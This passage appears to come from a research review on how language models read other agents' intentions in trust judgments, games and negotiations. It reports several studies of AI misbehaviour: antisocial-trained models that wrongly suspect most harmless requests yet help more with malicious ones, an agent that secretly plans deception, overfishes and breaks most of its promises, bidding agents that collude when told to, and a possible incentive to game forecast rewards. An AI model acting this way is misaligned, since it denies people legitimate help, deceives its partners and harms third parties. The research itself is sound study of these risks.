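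The antisocial models also saw bad intent in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the others. Reading a user's earlier requests changed the other models' judgments of ambiguous requests by 26 to 29 percentage points, but didn't change the antisocial models' judgments. Their belief about users in general was strong enough to stop them from using evidence about the individual. Despite their suspicion, they gave more help with malicious requests than the original model did.

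The researchers then tested cooperation in a simulated fishery. Five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, see what everyone took and talk about it. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 tons, so the agents can keep the lake full by taking 10 tons each.

| Group | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average survival in months |
|---|---|---|
| Five original models | 5 of 5 | 12.0 |
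| Five prosocial models | 6 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Five antisocial models | 0 of 15 | 1.1 |
| Four original, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 |
| Four original, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 |

A single antisocial agent ruined every group it joined. It took 23 tons on average in the first month, while the others took 10. In every run it privately planned to mislead the others, and it broke 82% of its promises about its next catch.

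Distrust alone doesn't explain lying about one's catch. The antisocial models may have adopted the motives they had read about, and their scores on dark personality traits also rose. Kumar and colleagues ruled out one version of this explanation by showing that groups still collapsed when the documents left out how AI assistants behave, and that training on texts about misaligned AI didn't produce the same beliefs about users. But a model can also learn to exploit others from stories about people. The comparison between a person and a device is better evidence about trust than the fishery is. The study didn't measure accuracy, because it had no real users whose motives could be checked against the models' judgments.

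Small amounts of text were enough to change the models' beliefs. When antisocial documents made up 1% of the training text, the models endorsed the antisocial account 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on ordinary web text alone.

### Recognizing a partner's strategy

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model play 250 games of 30 rounds. Each player scored 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the other player 0. The opponent followed one of five fixed strategies. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers read the probabilities it gave to each strategy and to defecting.

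By the end of its reasoning, the model had, in 88% of cases, identified an opponent that always cooperates. Its average probability of defecting against this opponent in the last ten rounds was 0.98. Each defection gives the model 5 instead of 3 and the opponent 0 instead of 3, so accurate prediction lowered the joint payoff from 6 to 5 per round.

Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, so the best reply is to cooperate. The model recognized this opponent only 51% of the time, and reasoning lowered its probability of choosing the best move from 0.71 to 0.35. In 95% of the rounds that ended with the wrong identification, the model had reached the right one earlier. It tended to cooperate when it recognized tit-for-tat, so in this case accurate identification was associated with a better joint outcome.

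The study measures accuracy about a target's rule of behavior. A tit-for-tat player applies the same rule to everyone but treats cooperators and defectors differently, so an agent that knows the rule also has dyadic accuracy.

An agent benefits from judging its partner accurately only if it acts on that judgment. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained probes to decode three open models' beliefs about an opponent who chose between two actions with fixed probabilities. The decoded beliefs were more accurate than those the models stated. Choosing the best reply to the decoded belief would have raised the model's own payoff in about 95% of games. Writing the belief into the prompt changed the models' choices considerably but didn't reliably improve their payoffs.

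In an earlier paper, *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), models played against 240 classical strategies. They detected an opponent's change of strategy within a few rounds but adapted less well than people. An earlier survey, *Agentic Large Language Models*, describes models as surprisingly cooperative in games that reward selfishness but surprisingly poor at games that require coordination.

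Coordination can fail because two agents reason about each other in the same way, as when two people meet in a corridor and both step to the same side. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a repeated game that pays both agents only when they choose different options. Its agents reason to a set depth. A depth-0 agent doesn't predict its partner, a depth-1 agent assumes its partner has depth 0, and a depth-2 agent assumes its partner has depth 1.

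Pairs whose depths differed by one always earned the maximum of 75 points. Two agents of depth 1 earned 0, because each expected the other to stand still, and two agents of depth 2 averaged at most 12. This comparison is close to a test of meta-accuracy, since an agent of depth 2 acts on what it thinks its partner expects of it. Predicting the partner correctly greatly improved the joint outcome, but deeper reasoning did not help in itself. Mu and colleagues therefore designed an agent that tracks which depth has best predicted its partner so far and acts on that.

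### Negotiators and each other's priorities

When two sides value issues differently, each can give way on the issues that matter less to it. To do so, a negotiator has to know which issues this particular partner cares about most, and differential accuracy measures that knowledge.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, ran 160 negotiations between language models over five issues, giving each side a private table of points. The negotiators identified their partner's top priority 51% of the time. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, though a fairer baseline would be always guessing the most common priority for the partner's role. The two sides reached agreement in 96% of the negotiations, but 77% of the deals missed the best option on the one issue where both sides wanted the same thing. Picking at random from the deals acceptable to both would have missed it about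 as often.

In another test, a model with its own points table read finished transcripts. It named the partner's top priority 67% of the time when its table matched the partner's and 52% of the time when their interests were opposed. The transcripts were identical, so the difference measures assumed similarity, the model's tendency to think its partner wants what it wants. Any test in which the two sides want similar things will overstate how well a model reads its partner.

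Meta-accuracy looked better. When a negotiator was asked what its partner believed the negotiator's top priority was, its answer matched the partner's stated belief 72.5% of the time. However, the same model answered all these questions for both sides, so it was predicting how it would itself read the transcript, which is easier than predicting how a different model would read it.

Pairs with more accurate knowledge of each other reached slightly better deals. The more accurate half lost 20.0% of the available joint value, and the less accurate half lost 21.3%. Li and colleagues measured accuracy after the deals were done, so they couldn't tell whether accuracy had caused the difference.

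*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested causation by giving some negotiators a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Two copies of a large Qwen model bargained over a car and nine other terms, such as delivery and warranty, 100 times in each condition. A negotiator's payoff is 0 at the point where it would walk away and 1 for its ideal deal.

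| Who knows the other's priorities | Buyer | Seller | Sum | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1.11 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.72 | 0.40 | 1.12 | 22% |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 1.15 | 14% |

The joint payoff rose a little, but informed sellers did worse than uninformed ones. They used the list to give buyers what they wanted and asked for little in return. The payoffs appear to cover only completed deals. If a failed negotiation counts as 0 for both sides, informing the seller alone lowers the average joint payoff from 0.95 to 0.87. This is because more negotiations failed, although that increase could be due to chance.

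The final price of a car was much more closely related to the first price mentioned than to how much either side cared about price. Requiring each agent to state what it would give and what it wanted in return didn't make deals more efficient.

Negotiators may also do better if a separate method infers their partner's preferences. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) uses Bayesian updating to combine a partner's offers and remarks, and reports better results than asking the language model directly. The method assumes that the partner is sincere, so a bluff could distort its estimates.

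### Models predicting other models

No study appears to have directly tested how well one language model forecasts another's behavior, but some results come close. In an example from *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a model's measured behavior correlated 0.37 with the average behavior of other models but only 0.20 with the model's own prediction, even though it had seen the exact test items. An agent that accurately predicts how models typically behave (Cronbach's "stereotype accuracy") may therefore predict a partner's behavior better than the partner does.

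In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their partner was to them, from 0% to 100%, before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Six of the models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They had switched completely to cooperating by the time the stated similarity reached somewhere between 60% and 80%.

Many of the models treated the score as the chance, b, that the partner would make the same choice. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier games, cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3b. If the partner otherwise defects, defecting yields 1, so cooperating is better when b is above 33%. If the partner otherwise does the opposite, defecting yields b + 5(1 − b), so cooperating is better only when b is above 71%. Philosophers disagree about this reasoning because the agent's choice doesn't cause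 the partner's. GPT-5.4 mini treated the partner as a separate decision-maker and defected even when the score was 100%.

Two agents that both reason this way reach a better joint outcome, but the accuracy of their similarity judgments had little effect on cooperation. Which test produced the similarity score made little difference, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. When models compared their own reasoning with a partner's, they consistently judged the two very similar. Assumed similarity led to cooperation more reliably than measured similarity did, so a partner that only appeared similar could exploit that assumption.

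### Coordination, exploitation and collusion

The argument that accurate agents cooperate better relies on games in which only doubt about the other player prevents cooperation. For example, a customer may refuse to pay in advance because the seller might not deliver. If the customer could simulate the seller first, an honest seller would make the sale, and both would gain from the seller being predictable. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) proves that simulation benefits both players in a broad class of trust games if it takes few enough resources.

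The same work shows that in other games simulation can help either player at the other's expense, or harm both. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) adds a case in which too much information destroys trust. The simulator learns only the probability of each of the other player's actions, while the other player sees the simulator's move before responding. The other player can then keep all the gains and leave the simulator with no more than it could have secured alone. The simulator therefore no longer has a reason to spend resources on a simulation, and the cooperation that depended on it disappears.

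Tirapongprasert and colleagues' model exploited an opponent as soon as it was sure the opponent would always cooperate. Cosentino and colleagues' informed sellers made concessions instead, so accurate knowledge doesn't always lead to exploitation. But the sellers conceded because they bargained poorly, not out of restraint, so better bargainers might still exploit what they know. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that more capable models act more consistently on a single underlying belief. This consistency makes them easier for partners to predict and should also make them better at using what they know about partners.

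Collusion is successful cooperation that harms someone else. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), the prompt told two bidding agents to signal with low bids, match a partner who bid low and punish one who didn't. Over ten rounds, the agents lowered their bids together and settled near their highest combined payoff. Whoever receives the bids would get less. The experiment shows that the agents can collude when instructed to, but not how often they would do so unprompted.

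Accurate judgment tends to help both sides when each doubts the other, and to help one side when that side is tempted to cheat. Evaluators can't distinguish these cases if they record only one agent's payoff, so they should record the payoffs of the agent, its partner and anyone else affected.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

Suppose a partner hunts stag 90% of the time if the agent hunted stag in the previous round, and 10% of the time if it hunted hare. A pessimistic agent predicts a 10% chance of stag and always hunts hare, while an optimistic agent predicts 90% and always hunts stag. Both are perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.09, but the pessimist earns 3 per round and the optimist earns 3.6.

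An agent can also make its own belief false by acting on it. An agent that expects tit-for-tat to cooperate whatever happens will defect, and its partner will then stop cooperating. If both go on defecting, the record soon looks the same as one against a partner who always defects. Tirapongprasert and colleagues' model saw only the last ten rounds, and its misreading of tit-for-tat grew as mutual defections filled them. It could still predict the next move correctly while being wrong about its partner.

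To expose such mistakes, a researcher can ask for two forecasts, one for each action the agent might take. The researcher should then choose the agent's action at random in a small share of rounds and score only the forecasts from those rounds. If the pessimist forecasts 10% for both actions, it will score 0.73 in rounds where it was randomly assigned to hunt stag, while a correct forecast of 90% would score 0.09. When the partner is also a program, the researcher can copy it and run both actions from the same point.

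Developers should be careful about rewarding agents for accurate forecasts in ordinary rounds, because this could give agents a reason to keep their partners away. If a partner never came back after the agent hunted hare, the agent could get a perfect forecasting score by always hunting hare and predicting that nobody would come.

Agents can also test their own beliefs, though they may lose points by doing so. Suppose an agent is stuck in mutual defection, with a 70% chance of another round after each one, and its partner either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. If the partner always defects, cooperating for two rounds loses the agent up to 2 points. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, the agent loses 1 point at first, then gains 2 in every later round as long as it keeps cooperating. The test is worthwhile if the agent believes there is at least a 32% chance that its partner plays tit-for-tat.

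Kumar and colleagues describe a slower loop that no agent can test in this way. Reports about how people use AI become training text, which shapes what later models expect of users. If those expectations change how models treat people, they may change what the next reports describe.
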